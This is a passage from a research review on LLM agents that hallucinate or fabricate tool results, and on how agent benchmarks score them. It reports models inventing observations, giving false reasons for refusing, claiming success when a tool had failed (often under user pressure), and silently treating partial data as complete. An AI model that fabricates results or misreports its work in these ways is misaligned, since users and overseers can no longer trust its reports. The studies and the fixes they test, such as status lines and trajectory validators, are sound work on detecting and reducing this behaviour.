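|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

The model trained with reasoning became much worse at detecting when it had no tools, and a decline in instruction following does not fully explain this. Its score on a standard instruction-following test fell only from 62.4 to 59.8. Its tool use improved, with its score on BFCL's multi-turn tool-calling tasks rising from 13.6 to 23.5.

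The rise might still reflect a habit of calling tools, so in a second experiment Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model without tools, on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. As its arithmetic improved, its hallucination rates on both tool tasks also rose.

They also compared existing models with versions that reason more. Some of these versions were distilled models, which are trained on text written by a stronger reasoning model. Other models have a reasoning mode that can be turned on or off, or come in separate standard and reasoning editions. Each cell in the table gives the hallucination rate with less reasoning, then with more.

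| Model | Comparison | No-tool task (%) | Distractor task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard, distilled from R1 | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard, distilled from R1 | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off, on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off, on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B (July 2025) | Standard, reasoning edition | 3.4 → 29.4 | 24.0 → 32.1 |
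| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | Standard, reasoning edition | 3.7 → 6.1 | 23.3 → 30.7 |
| DeepSeek, 671B | V3, R1 | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi K2, 1T | Standard, reasoning edition | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the model that had reached 90.2%. Adding an instruction not to use any tool it hadn't received lowered the rate only to 87.5%. The other remedy was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. The better reply admitted when the tool was missing instead of making up a result, and used the tool when it was available instead of refusing. This training cut the no-tool rate to 55.8% and the distractor rate from 100% to 71.4%, but it also lowered the reward from 0.45 to 0.34.

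They conclude that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes the model less useful. One run of one method can't establish that. *ToolRLA* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its harness lists every valid tool at each step and answers a call to an unknown tool with an error message and the valid names. About 5% of its supervised training examples show a model recovering from such an error. After reinforcement learning, calls to invented tools had fallen from about 8% to under 1%. The model usually had a suitable tool, which is an easier problem than having none, but the result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models invent more tools.

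### How far reasoning is to blame

Yin and colleagues say that hallucination is most closely associated with the reasoning step itself. Their best evidence is the gap between the two trained models, which hallucinated at rates of 90.2% with reasoning and 41.4% without. But the model with reasoning also learned more. Its reward rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other model, and its hallucination rate on the no-tool task rose by 55.4 points, compared with 6.6. Hallucination therefore rose about eight times as much for about four times the gain in reward. If the rise came from learning the task well, a model that learned equally well without reasoning might also invent many tools. A fairer comparison would use an earlier checkpoint of the reasoning model, from when its reward was also 0.28. Yin and colleagues could make this comparison because they saved checkpoints every 100 steps.

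The model's training also matters, because every task came with tools that could solve it and the model never earned a reward for saying that a tool was missing. Transluce made a similar suggestion about o3. The GSM8K experiment is better evidence for a general effect of reasoning because it involved no tools. However, it had no comparison model trained on arithmetic without written reasoning, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning.

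The judge's rules also make the 90.2% hard to interpret. The judge counted a reply as a hallucination if the model tried to call the missing tool, even if it made up no result. The user had named the tool, and the system prompt said only "You are a helpful assistant," so a model trained to send a request and wait might reasonably send one here. A real harness would return an error, and the model could then tell the user that the tool didn't exist. The rate therefore combines harmless attempts with fabricated observations, such as the restaurant's address, and Yin and colleagues don't say how many of each there were. They checked a sample of the judge's decisions by hand and found that the vast majority agreed with human judgement, but the rule itself is still too broad.

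Iyer (2026) tested ten hosted models in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* and found that they called invented tools mainly when they wrote calls as raw text, with nothing to constrain the tool name.

All the reinforcement learning experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model. The other comparisons include models with up to a trillion parameters, but the differences are often small. The cleanest test of reasoning at the moment of answering uses the Qwen3 models that can switch reasoning on or off, because the weights are the same in both modes. On the no-tool task, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-8B's hallucinations from 12 to 16 out of 296 and Qwen3-32B's from 15 to 26. Neither increase is clearly larger than chance would produce. Qwen3-8B's rise of 20.6 points on the distractor task is much harder to attribute to chance.

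The distilled models show the largest gaps on the no-tool task, but they differ from the standard models in more than reasoning. DeepSeek built its distilled 7B model from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, not from the general-purpose assistant in Yin and colleagues' comparison, and distilled it using only supervised fine-tuning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning alone tends to increase hallucination, while a full sequence of both can reduce it, but treats the matter as unsettled.

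Still, the model with more reasoning did worse on both tasks in all eight pairs. If the pairs were independent and reasoning made no difference, this would happen on a given task about once in 256 times. The ways developers trained reasoning models up to 2025 probably made them more prone to act as if they had a tool. It is much less clear whether the written reasoning caused this.

Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models by comparing internal activity before and after the arithmetic training, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Similarity stayed above 0.9 for arithmetic questions but fell below 0.75 in some layers for tool requests, which suggests that the training had disrupted how the model handles tools. But in the model trained on tool use with reasoning, the one that reached 90.2%, similarity fell to roughly 0.86–0.88 for both tool tasks and arithmetic. Because this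 change affected arithmetic about as much as tool use, it does little to explain why the model invents tools.

In at least one kind of test, the amount of reasoning seems to have little effect on how often newer models hallucinate. *HalluWorld* (2026) asks models about a simulated grid world whose true state the researchers know. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8% of questions both with reasoning disabled and at its high setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at its maximum. The exception was Sonnet on questions about causes, where its rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. The test doesn't involve missing tools, but it is evidence against the idea that more reasoning generally means more hallucination.

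### A call that succeeds but returns nothing usable

Most deployed agents have tools, but these sometimes return nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 1,024 items. Each item is a request for an exact value from a fictional internal system, such as a bank account balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin reading. The harness makes the model call the right tool, and every call returns the same unusable result, so retrying can't help.

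Sethi and colleagues count two kinds of reply as dishonest. In a fabrication, the model gives a value without any warning. The value may be invented, such as a balance of $4,182.30, or it may be a garbled string from the tool, repeated as if it were the balance. In an unfaithful refusal, the model declines but gives a false reason, such as that it isn't allowed to access account balances when the tool exists to do that.

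Sethi and colleagues ran the full set of tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash and based their main results on the 688 items that call for something the tool was meant to provide. With a short prompt that included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned, 14.1% of replies were dishonest, almost all of them fabrications. With a neutral prompt that lacked this instruction, the rate was 10.2%. With the standard prompts of three popular agent frameworks, the rates were 12.1% for smolagents, 13.4% for LlamaIndex and 24.7% for CrewAI. The researchers also read the prompts of nine frameworks and found no instructions in any of them for what the model should do when a tool fails.

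The rates depended heavily on what came back from the tool.

| Tool result | Status reported | Dishonest, neutral prompt (%) | Dishonest, "use the returned value" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value redacted | OK | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| Value corrupted | OK | 16.3 | 23.3 |
| Value out of date or unavailable | OK | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| Field missing | OK | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Empty result | OK | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Result cut off | OK | 8.1 | 3.5 |
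| Server error | Error | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Timeout | Error | 1.2 | 0.0 |

When the tool reported an error, the model given the second prompt was honest in all 172 cases, as the two-box example predicts, because the error revealed the hidden fact. Fabrication rates were highest when the result had something else in place of the value. Some of these fabrications must be the model passing on a placeholder, which is a bad answer but a different failure from o3 inventing a laptop. Sethi and colleagues don't report how many fabrications were of each kind.

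Three other models, tested with fewer prompts, also fabricated more when the prompt told them to use the returned value. The increase was 17.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 6.2 for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 5.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Absolute rates of fabrication were higher for the smaller models.

Sethi and colleagues then tried to prevent the problem by changing the prompt.

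| Change to the prompt | Dishonest replies (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.10 |
| Add an instruction to check the result | 6.54 |
| Replace "use the returned value" with an instruction to check it | 4.51 |
| Require a line before the answer giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED | 0.87 |

With the status line, 92 items improved and one got worse. The other two prompts tell the model to check the result but still require an answer and offer no approved alternative. The status line makes "the retrieval failed" a correct way to complete the task, so the model can follow its instructions without making up a value.

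The order of writing probably helps too. The model has to write down the status of the tool result before it writes the answer, and it then bases the answer on that line.

The status line also lists what counts as a failure, including a null, a redacted placeholder and unreadable text, and a model might do better with that list alone. A bigger limitation is that every tool in the test failed. A model that wrote FAILED every time would have scored perfectly, so the experiment can't show how often the line makes a model reject a good result.

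The same line worked with the frameworks' own prompts, though less completely. It cut dishonest replies from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex, from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents and, on a held-out half of the domains, from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI. Developers can also treat a missing line as a warning sign, since nearly half of the replies without it contained a fabrication, while more than 99% of replies marked FAILED were honest.

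### Pressure and partial results in recent models

Developers now test for what o3 did. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives its models 500 requests that need a tool they don't have, such as one for running code, and 500 that refer to missing content, such as an attachment. Other researchers have published rates of this behavior for recent models whose tools exist but fail.

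In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a request and a tool result that clearly reported a problem, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test run. People then labelled 3,600 replies. The table gives the rate of false success, where the model claims to have done something it couldn't have done.

| Model | Ordinary prompt (%) | Told to be transparent (%) | Required fields (%) |
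|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5 | 20.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

Claude Sonnet 5's false success rate was 34%, compared with 0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on reported errors, and most of the difference comes from the requests. A fifth of the requests to Sonnet were neutral. The rest pressured the model by saying that the user expected a certain answer, was in a hurry, wanted one of a fixed set of answers, or wanted the failure hidden. Among the three largest models (Sonnet, Terra and Nemotron), false success reached 85% when the user wanted one of a fixed set of answers and was near zero for neutral requests, urgent ones and those with an expected answer. Their overall average was 28.5%, which implies a rate of somewhat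 over half when the user wanted the failure hidden. So these models usually report a visible error honestly unless the request leaves no room for an honest answer.

The last column shows the results when the prompt required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. Like Sethi and colleagues' status line, these gave the model an acceptable way to report failure, even to a user who had demanded a choice. Useful replies also rose from 74.9% to 98.8%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they changed several things at once and included no working tools.

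Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used a more realistic setting. Their agents worked through 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, while the harness made selected tool calls fail. Every task was designed to have another way to get the answer. The table shows the percentage of 2,100 such runs that ended in each way.

| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
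|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 26.9 | 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 18.1 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0 | 48.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9 | 55.2 | 25.9 |

Haiku succeeded almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but when it failed, it gave a false answer about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate of fabrication here and the lowest rate of false success in Zhu and colleagues' test, so neither ranking is strong evidence of how honest a model is in general.

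Agents again did worst when a failed tool call looked like a successful one. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabrication, and even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2%. In one task, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. The agent made a false claim about what a real observation covered, rather than inventing an observation.

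Kaynar and colleagues tested the effect of the tool's output by changing only what it returned and keeping the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated values in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. An instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication when errors were visible, but not when data was partial. In that case fabrication went from 38% to 40%, presumably because the agents didn't notice that anything was missing.

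Checking the answer afterwards has a similar weakness. Kaynar and colleagues added a stronger model to supervise the agent and code to compare the agent's answer with the tool results. Together these cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% with partial data. If the agent receives half the rows and reports their sum as the total, its answer is still consistent with the tool results.

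Finally, they removed the agents' written reasoning. The share of correct answers hardly changed, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, with increases in every model and for every type of failure. With partial data, fabrication rose from 38% to 52%. This is strong evidence against a general rule that reasoning makes agents invent results. It doesn't contradict Yin and colleagues' measurements, since their largest effects came from training, and their no-tool task gave the model no result to examine. An agent that receives half a sales table has a chance to notice the missing rows if it reasons before answering.

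## Scoring final answers versus checking what the agent did

An invented bank balance looks just like one a tool returned, so the final answer alone rarely reveals a fabrication. Yet researchers usually score agents by comparing the final answer with a reference text. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram) tests how much this matters by re-scoring 33,583 trajectories from 13 agents that had used simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools.

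The benchmark's reference texts described the tasks but left out the correct values. For a question about the weather in Mumbai, the reference might be "Weather analysis for Mumbai". The simplest scoring method, a text-matching rule, could accept an answer that contained just one of the reference's first few longer words. An answer that mentioned Mumbai could therefore pass even if it gave the wrong temperature.

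### Four checks on a weather question

Most of the simulated tools always return the same result for the same call, so Gurram could compute what an agent should have seen. Rerunning 10,396 recorded calls reproduced every result. A program called the validator then applies four checks:

- **Tools:** the agent executed every call that the task requires.
- **Parameters:** those calls ran with the right arguments.
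- **State:** if the task changes something, the agent made exactly the required changes.
- **Values:** the answer contains every required value, and the correct observations support all the values in it.

Suppose a user asks for the temperature and humidity in Lisbon, and the weather tool would return 21 degrees and 60%. The reference text is "Weather analysis for Lisbon".

| What the agent did | Answer | Tools | Parameters | Values | Text matching |
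|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up Lisbon | Lisbon: 21 degrees, 60% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Correct |
| Looked up Lisbon and misreported the result | Lisbon: 27 degrees, 60% | Pass | Pass | Fail | Correct |
| Looked up Porto | Lisbon: 16 degrees, 75% | Pass | Fail | Fail | Correct |
| Looked up nothing and made a lucky guess | Lisbon: 21 degrees, 60% | Fail | Fail | Pass | Correct |

The validator accepts only the first trajectory. The state check doesn't apply, because looking up the weather changes nothing. If the user had also asked the agent to add a picnic to the calendar, the validator would compare the events the agent created with the one it should have created, and a duplicate event would fail the check.

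The table below gives the accuracy of seven models as a percentage. Each model has 306 trajectories, except o3-mini, which has 35. A panel of three language models compared each answer with the reference text and decided by majority vote.

| Model | Text matching | Panel of model judges | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3 | 48.6 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2 | 34.0 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.2 | 43.1 | 66.3 |
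| GPT-4.1-nano | 60.8 | 20.6 | 56.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.3 | 30.4 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.6 | 28.1 | 32.7 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 63.4 | 29.4 | 5.6 |

Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 94% of its trajectories, but its answers named the right city or event, so text matching accepted 63.4% of them, while the validator accepted 5.6%. Text matching also ranked o3-mini sixth out of seven models, while the validator ranked it first.

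The validator could be wrong too, so Gurram compared it with three human annotators, who had seen only the vague reference texts. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but their majority differed from the validator on 18 of 85 trajectories. An adjudicator compared these 18 with the correct tool results and sided with the validator in 16 cases. The other two were ambiguous. In eight of the cases, the agent had run no tool and described a plausible result.

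Checking trajectories also requires knowing what the agent should have done. The benchmark's lists of correct calls contradicted the user's question in 360 of 945 tasks, for example by naming a different product. Gurram therefore worked out the correct calls from the questions. Using the benchmark's lists would have lowered average accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%.

### One wrong argument

The scoring method also affects what researchers conclude from experiments. In one experiment, Gurram changed one argument in the agent's first call just before it ran, for example from London to Manchester. The agent received the result for the changed argument and carried on. Gurram compared 1,085 such runs with unaltered runs of the same tasks by the same models.

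The wrong argument raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5% when answers were scored by the validator. When the panel of judges scored them, the rate rose 2.5 points, from 67.2% to 69.7%, which is within sampling error. With text matching, it fell by 3.2 points. A judge can't tell London's temperature from Manchester's if the reference doesn't include a temperature, and the panel had already marked most answers wrong before the change.

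The agents could have noticed the wrong result and repeated the call, but they rarely did. Of the 286 runs that went from right to wrong, 157 failed because the agent never made the call with the correct argument. Gemini-2.0-Flash's error rate rose only from 94.9% to 95.4%, because it made so few calls that there was rarely an argument to change. A robustness test that ignored this would have given it a good score for not using its tools.

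Re-scoring with the validator also changed the results for a safeguard that Gurram had built. The safeguard made an agent decline to answer after repeated tool errors, or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. When answers were scored by text matching, it cut GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks. Declining always reduces wrong answers, and declining equally often at random would have cut them to 37.1%. Under the validator's scoring, the unprotected agent got 100 of the 186 declined tasks wrong, whereas 186 tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 wrong answers. Gurram withdrew the earlier claims for the safeguard.

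### Answers written before the action ran

Gurram counted a trajectory as fabricated if the agent received no tool output but stated a result as though it had. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash, and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are lower bounds, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

Unlike the version of o3 that Transluce tested, these agents had working tools. Their harness ran a prompted ReAct loop without a stop sequence, so a model could write an action to look up the weather and then report the weather in a final answer before the harness ran the lookup. When the harness found a final answer, it ended the run without executing the action. This happened in 462 of the 469 proprietary-model trajectories in which no tool call was executed.

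Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its native format for tool calls. But the harness can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o without a stop sequence called a tool in every run. The simulated tools don't seem to be the cause. In a separate set of 320 paired runs, agents fabricated results in 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

The exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The models are old by current standards, and one person designed and ran the analysis and developed the validator's rules while looking at some of the same data. The single harness also didn't tell agents the names of the tools' parameters. Including the names raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 28.2% to 54.5%.

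The comparison of scoring methods is more reliable because each method scored the same trajectories. But these references were unusually uninformative, and text matching would presumably do better if they contained the right values.

A more recent study of web agents supports the same conclusion. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) kept the agents' runs fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. Telling the judge to look for recorded evidence of success, instead of predicting whether the agent had probably succeeded, could remove most of one agent's lead over another without changing their order.

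### Recorded demonstrations and live runs

Another way to check what an agent does is to compare each action with a recording of a person doing the task. *Mind2Web* (2023), an early benchmark for web agents, uses saved copies of real web pages and human demonstrations. At each step, the agent sees the page the person saw and must predict the person's next action. In a live test, the agent's actions take effect and determine what it sees next.

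*TRACER* (2026), a study of how agents select tools, calls these two setups teacher-forcing and free-running. Under teacher-forcing, the test records the agent's choice but continues with the correct one, so a mistake can't affect the next step. This is useful for studying one component on its own, but it hides compounding errors.

Suppose an agent picks the wrong date at step two of a ten-step flight booking. A recorded test puts it back on the right page at step three, so it can still score 90%. In a live test, it books the wrong flight unless it notices the mistake. If each step independently has a 90% chance of being right and the agent never recovers from a mistake, it completes the task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The real figure could be lower, because after a mistake the agent is on a page that the recorded demonstration never reached.

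Errors can compound quickly. *CTE-Bench* (2026) has models predict how a piece of software will respond to a series of calls, with each model relying on its own earlier predictions. In the median scenario, the first mistake came at the second or third call. After ten calls, even the best model had predicted every response correctly in only 9.8% of scenarios.

A low final score does not show that errors compounded across steps. In *Less Is More* (2026), an agent with a tool loop gave the right result in 25.0% of tasks, compared with 58.3% for a simpler approach using the same model. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and the paper notes that 90% accuracy per step would give a success rate of roughly 59%. For compounding alone to reduce the rate to 25%, accuracy per step would have to be about 75%. The paper acknowledges that it did not isolate this cause, and it also reports that agents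 moved between tools without converging and misreported correct results.

Recorded tests also mark valid alternatives as wrong. For some text fields in Mind2Web, the only action counted as correct is to start typing immediately. The agent in *ScribeAgent* (2024) loses credit because it clicks on the field first, as many people would. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, reduces this problem by merging several demonstrations of each task into a graph. An agent can then take any recorded route to the goal, though it still can't take one that nobody recorded.

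### How far the scores differ

The size and even the direction of the gap between recorded and live scores depend on whether the recorded score counts steps or whole tasks. *UItron* (2025) tested phone agents on tasks in Chinese apps, first against recordings and then on real phones. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Steps that match the recording | Tasks in which every step matches | Tasks completed live |
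|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4 | 29.3 | 38.9 |
| UItron-7B | 82.7 | 40.5 | 44.4 |
| UItron-72B | 84.1 | 47.4 | 54.1 |

The step scores greatly overstate how well the agents perform. The tasks averaged five steps, and 0.841⁵ is 42%, so compounding explains most of the difference between UItron-72B's first two scores. Requiring every step to match underestimates the agents, because a live agent can take another route or correct a mistake. The live test used only 86 of the 109 tasks, and GPT-4o judged the results, so the differences of four to ten points between the last two columns are approximate. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes a larger gap for one 2024 agent, which scored 12% on recordings and 36% online.

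Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, work out when a recorded step score says something about live success. Let M be the chance that the agent's action matches the demonstrated one, and η the chance that it chooses a different but valid action. The chance of an invalid action on a recorded screen is then 1 − M − η. Let H be the number of steps. C measures how far the screens the agent reaches differ from those in the recordings, and equals 1 if they occur equally often. The chance J of completing the task satisfies

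J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η).

For example, an agent might match the demonstration 80% of the time on a five-step task with C = 1. If another 15% of its actions are valid alternatives, it succeeds at least 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75% of the time. If only another 5% are valid, the guaranteed rate drops to 1 − 5 × 0.15 = 25%, although the recorded score is still 80%. With C = 2, the guaranteed rate falls to 50% in the first case, and the formula guarantees no successes in the second. The formula also assumes that the agent never reaches a screen missing from the recordings, which is unrealistic for most live tasks.

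The two scores can be only loosely related, as they were for Yang and colleagues' own models. Training raised step accuracy on a cleaned-up version of Mind2Web by 8.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 6.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. On Online-Mind2Web, a live benchmark, the smaller model gained 4.0 points and the larger one 8.7.

In *UI-S1*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried an intermediate test. The agent still sees recorded screens, but its history contains its own earlier thoughts and actions instead of the demonstrator's. The test ends when an action doesn't match the recorded one. The table compares scores on this test with ordinary step matching on AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks, and with live success on AndroidWorld, a simulated phone. All figures are in per cent.

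| Model | Recorded steps matched | Recorded tasks completed with own history | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 72.5 | 14.0 | 33.0 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 69.2 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| UI-S1-7B | 68.2 | 16.3 | 34.0 |
| OS-Genesis-7B | 44.4 | 3.0 | 17.4 |

AgentCPM and UI-S1 have almost the same step score, but UI-S1 completes twice as many live tasks. Across the models Lu and colleagues compared, step matching accounted for 47% of the variation in live scores, and the test with the agent's own history accounted for 93%. This is promising, but it rests on a small number of models, and Lu and colleagues trained UI-S1 with a procedure much like the test. The new test also still penalises valid alternatives, which probably helps explain why its scores are so far below the live ones. It seems better for ranking agents than for estimating how often they succeed.

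### What live tests get wrong

*WebRetriever* (2026) reports that researchers have increasingly moved to live benchmarks for web agents. One reason is that recordings go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues checked 650 Mind2Web tasks for *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated demonstrations. They built a replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites.

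Reported success rates for several agents were near 90% on WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, four of the six agents that Xue and colleagues tested completed about 30% of tasks, and the best, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61%. Both benchmarks are live, so this drop doesn't measure the difference between recorded and live testing. Part of the drop reflects WebVoyager's easier tasks. A simple agent that ran a Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a WebVoyager sample but only 22% of an Online-Mind2Web one.

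The rest is probably related to scoring. WebVoyager's automatic judge reads the agent's final response, and Xue and colleagues found that it often accepted responses containing hallucinations. Gurram found the same weakness in text matching. Xue and colleagues' own judge evaluates the agent's actions and key screenshots instead of its final response, and it agreed with people about 85% of the time.

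Live websites also change between runs, which *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) identifies as an obstacle to checking success automatically. A simulated environment avoids this. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had agents fix a simulated customer's phone, for example by getting the customer to turn off airplane mode. The benchmark checks whether the phone works at the end, so any way of fixing it counts.

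GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points lower when it had to guide the customer than when it controlled everything itself, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Both conditions were again live, so these figures show the effect of working through the customer. The customer was a language model, and in 6% of the phone-support conversations that annotators reviewed, it made a mistake that prevented the agent from succeeding.

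### A fair test of reasoning-only and looped agents

A fair test would run the same model on the same tasks under five conditions.

| Condition | Thoughts | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | None |
| Thoughts only | Yes | None |
| Observations only | No | After each action |
| Both | Yes | After each action |
| Text in advance | Yes | All at the start |

The 2022 ReAct experiments tested factual questions with and without thoughts, both when observations were available and when they weren't. Subtracting the benefit of thoughts without observations from their benefit with observations shows whether observations make thoughts more useful. The difference is (27.4 − 25.7) − (29.4 − 28.7) = 1.0 point on HotpotQA and (60.9 − 58.9) − (56.3 − 57.1) = 2.8 points on FEVER. Both differences are small, but we couldn't calculate them by comparing only ReAct and chain of thought.

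The fifth condition separates the effect of having information from the effect of being able to act on it along the way. The harness would copy every observation, including the useless ones, from the agent's run with both thoughts and observations into the prompt of a model that can't act. If that model did as well as the looped agent, the loop's advantage would come from the retrieved text. If it did worse, thinking between observations would have some value of its own. If it did better, that would suggest the loop was hurting performance. The model benefits from the looped agent's choice of what to look up, so this condition can't measure skill at searching.

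When a task also requires the agent to change something, the models without observations could write a complete list of commands for the harness to run, and the model with information in advance could receive a full description of the starting state. Barres and colleagues did something similar in a third condition of their phone-support experiment. They gave the agent the correct sequence of calls, which removed most of the planning but left the work of guiding the customer.

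Scoring must use criteria that every condition can meet. Gurram's full validator would fail every reasoning-only answer, since a model without tools can't make the required call. The main score should therefore depend on whether the answer's values are correct or, for tasks that change something, on the final state. The tool and parameter checks can then help explain the results. This makes the main score more lenient. Of 1,040 trajectories that Gurram scored both ways, 49.4% passed when only the values were checked, and 41.5% passed the full set of checks.

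The choice of tasks matters just as much. The loop is guaranteed to win on questions like Gurram's, where only the tool can supply the answer, but has little chance to help with arithmetic. The test should include both kinds and report them separately. It should also tell the reasoning-only model that it has no tools and count "I can't look that up" separately from a wrong answer, since otherwise the test encourages guessing.

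Token budgets should be equal because a loop usually uses more tokens than reasoning alone. The reasoning-only model should be allowed to use the extra tokens for longer reasoning or for a majority vote over several sampled answers, which nearly matched ReAct on FEVER in 2022. The budget should count tokens read as well as tokens written, since a loop rereads its history at every step. When the budget runs out, every system should have to answer, so that the looped agent doesn't lose just because it was still searching.

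The cost of running the same model can vary widely with the harness. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% on Online-Mind2Web with a harness that cost $246 to run and 40.0% with one that cost $1,577. The more expensive harness completed ten more of the 300 tasks.

Even those ten tasks could be due to chance. Gurram found that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini, with randomness set to zero, received different verdicts on about 15% of tasks. If two conditions differ on 15% of 300 tasks only by chance, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 1.96 × √(0.15/300), or 4.4 points. Running each condition four times and averaging the scores would halve that margin.

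## Which recorded trajectories make good training data

By checking what an agent did, a developer can discard trajectories that reached the right answer by luck. But some sets of properly completed trajectories still produce much better models than others. The agent that produced the trajectories is usually called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student.

### ReAct before and after fine-tuning

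When Yao and colleagues tested four prompting methods on versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct scored lowest on HotpotQA. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples. They then fine-tuned the same models for each method on 3,000 trajectories with correct answers, and ReAct scored highest. The 8B model fine-tuned on ReAct trajectories beat the 62B model with any of the four prompts, and the 62B model fine-tuned the same way beat the 540B model with any of them.

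Training on bare answers or chains of thought worked much less well than training on Act or ReAct trajectories. Yao and colleagues argue that this is because a model trained on reasoning alone memorises facts, some possibly hallucinated, while a model trained on trajectories learns how to look facts up. In the Colorado orogeny example, a chain of thought that states the elevation of the High Plains helps with very few other questions. A record of searching, getting an ambiguous page and searching again shows a method that works for many. In the hand-labelled sample, 14% of the chains with correct answers still included something false. At that rate, about 420 of the 3,000 training examples would contain errors.

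Unlike the models trained on chains of thought, those trained on trajectories could also search Wikipedia during the test. Search access can't fully explain the difference in results, because ReAct still came last when models were prompted to use it without training, even though they could search. The small models seem to have needed the training to use the tool well.

### Four teachers on the same tasks

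*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares teachers while keeping the format the same. The researchers turned questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into tasks that an agent does by typing commands in a Linux terminal. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for each task. Of 36,846 candidate tasks, the researchers kept the 15,389 whose reference solution passed the tests in a container, which is a disposable, isolated environment.

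Four models then attempted the tasks in the same harness. Yang and colleagues took 8,100 successful trajectories from each, all on a common set of tasks, and used them to fine-tune Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The table gives success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks. Before this fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 2.5% and Qwen3-32B scored 3.4%.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score (%) | Turns per trajectory | 8B student (%) | 32B student (%) |
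|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
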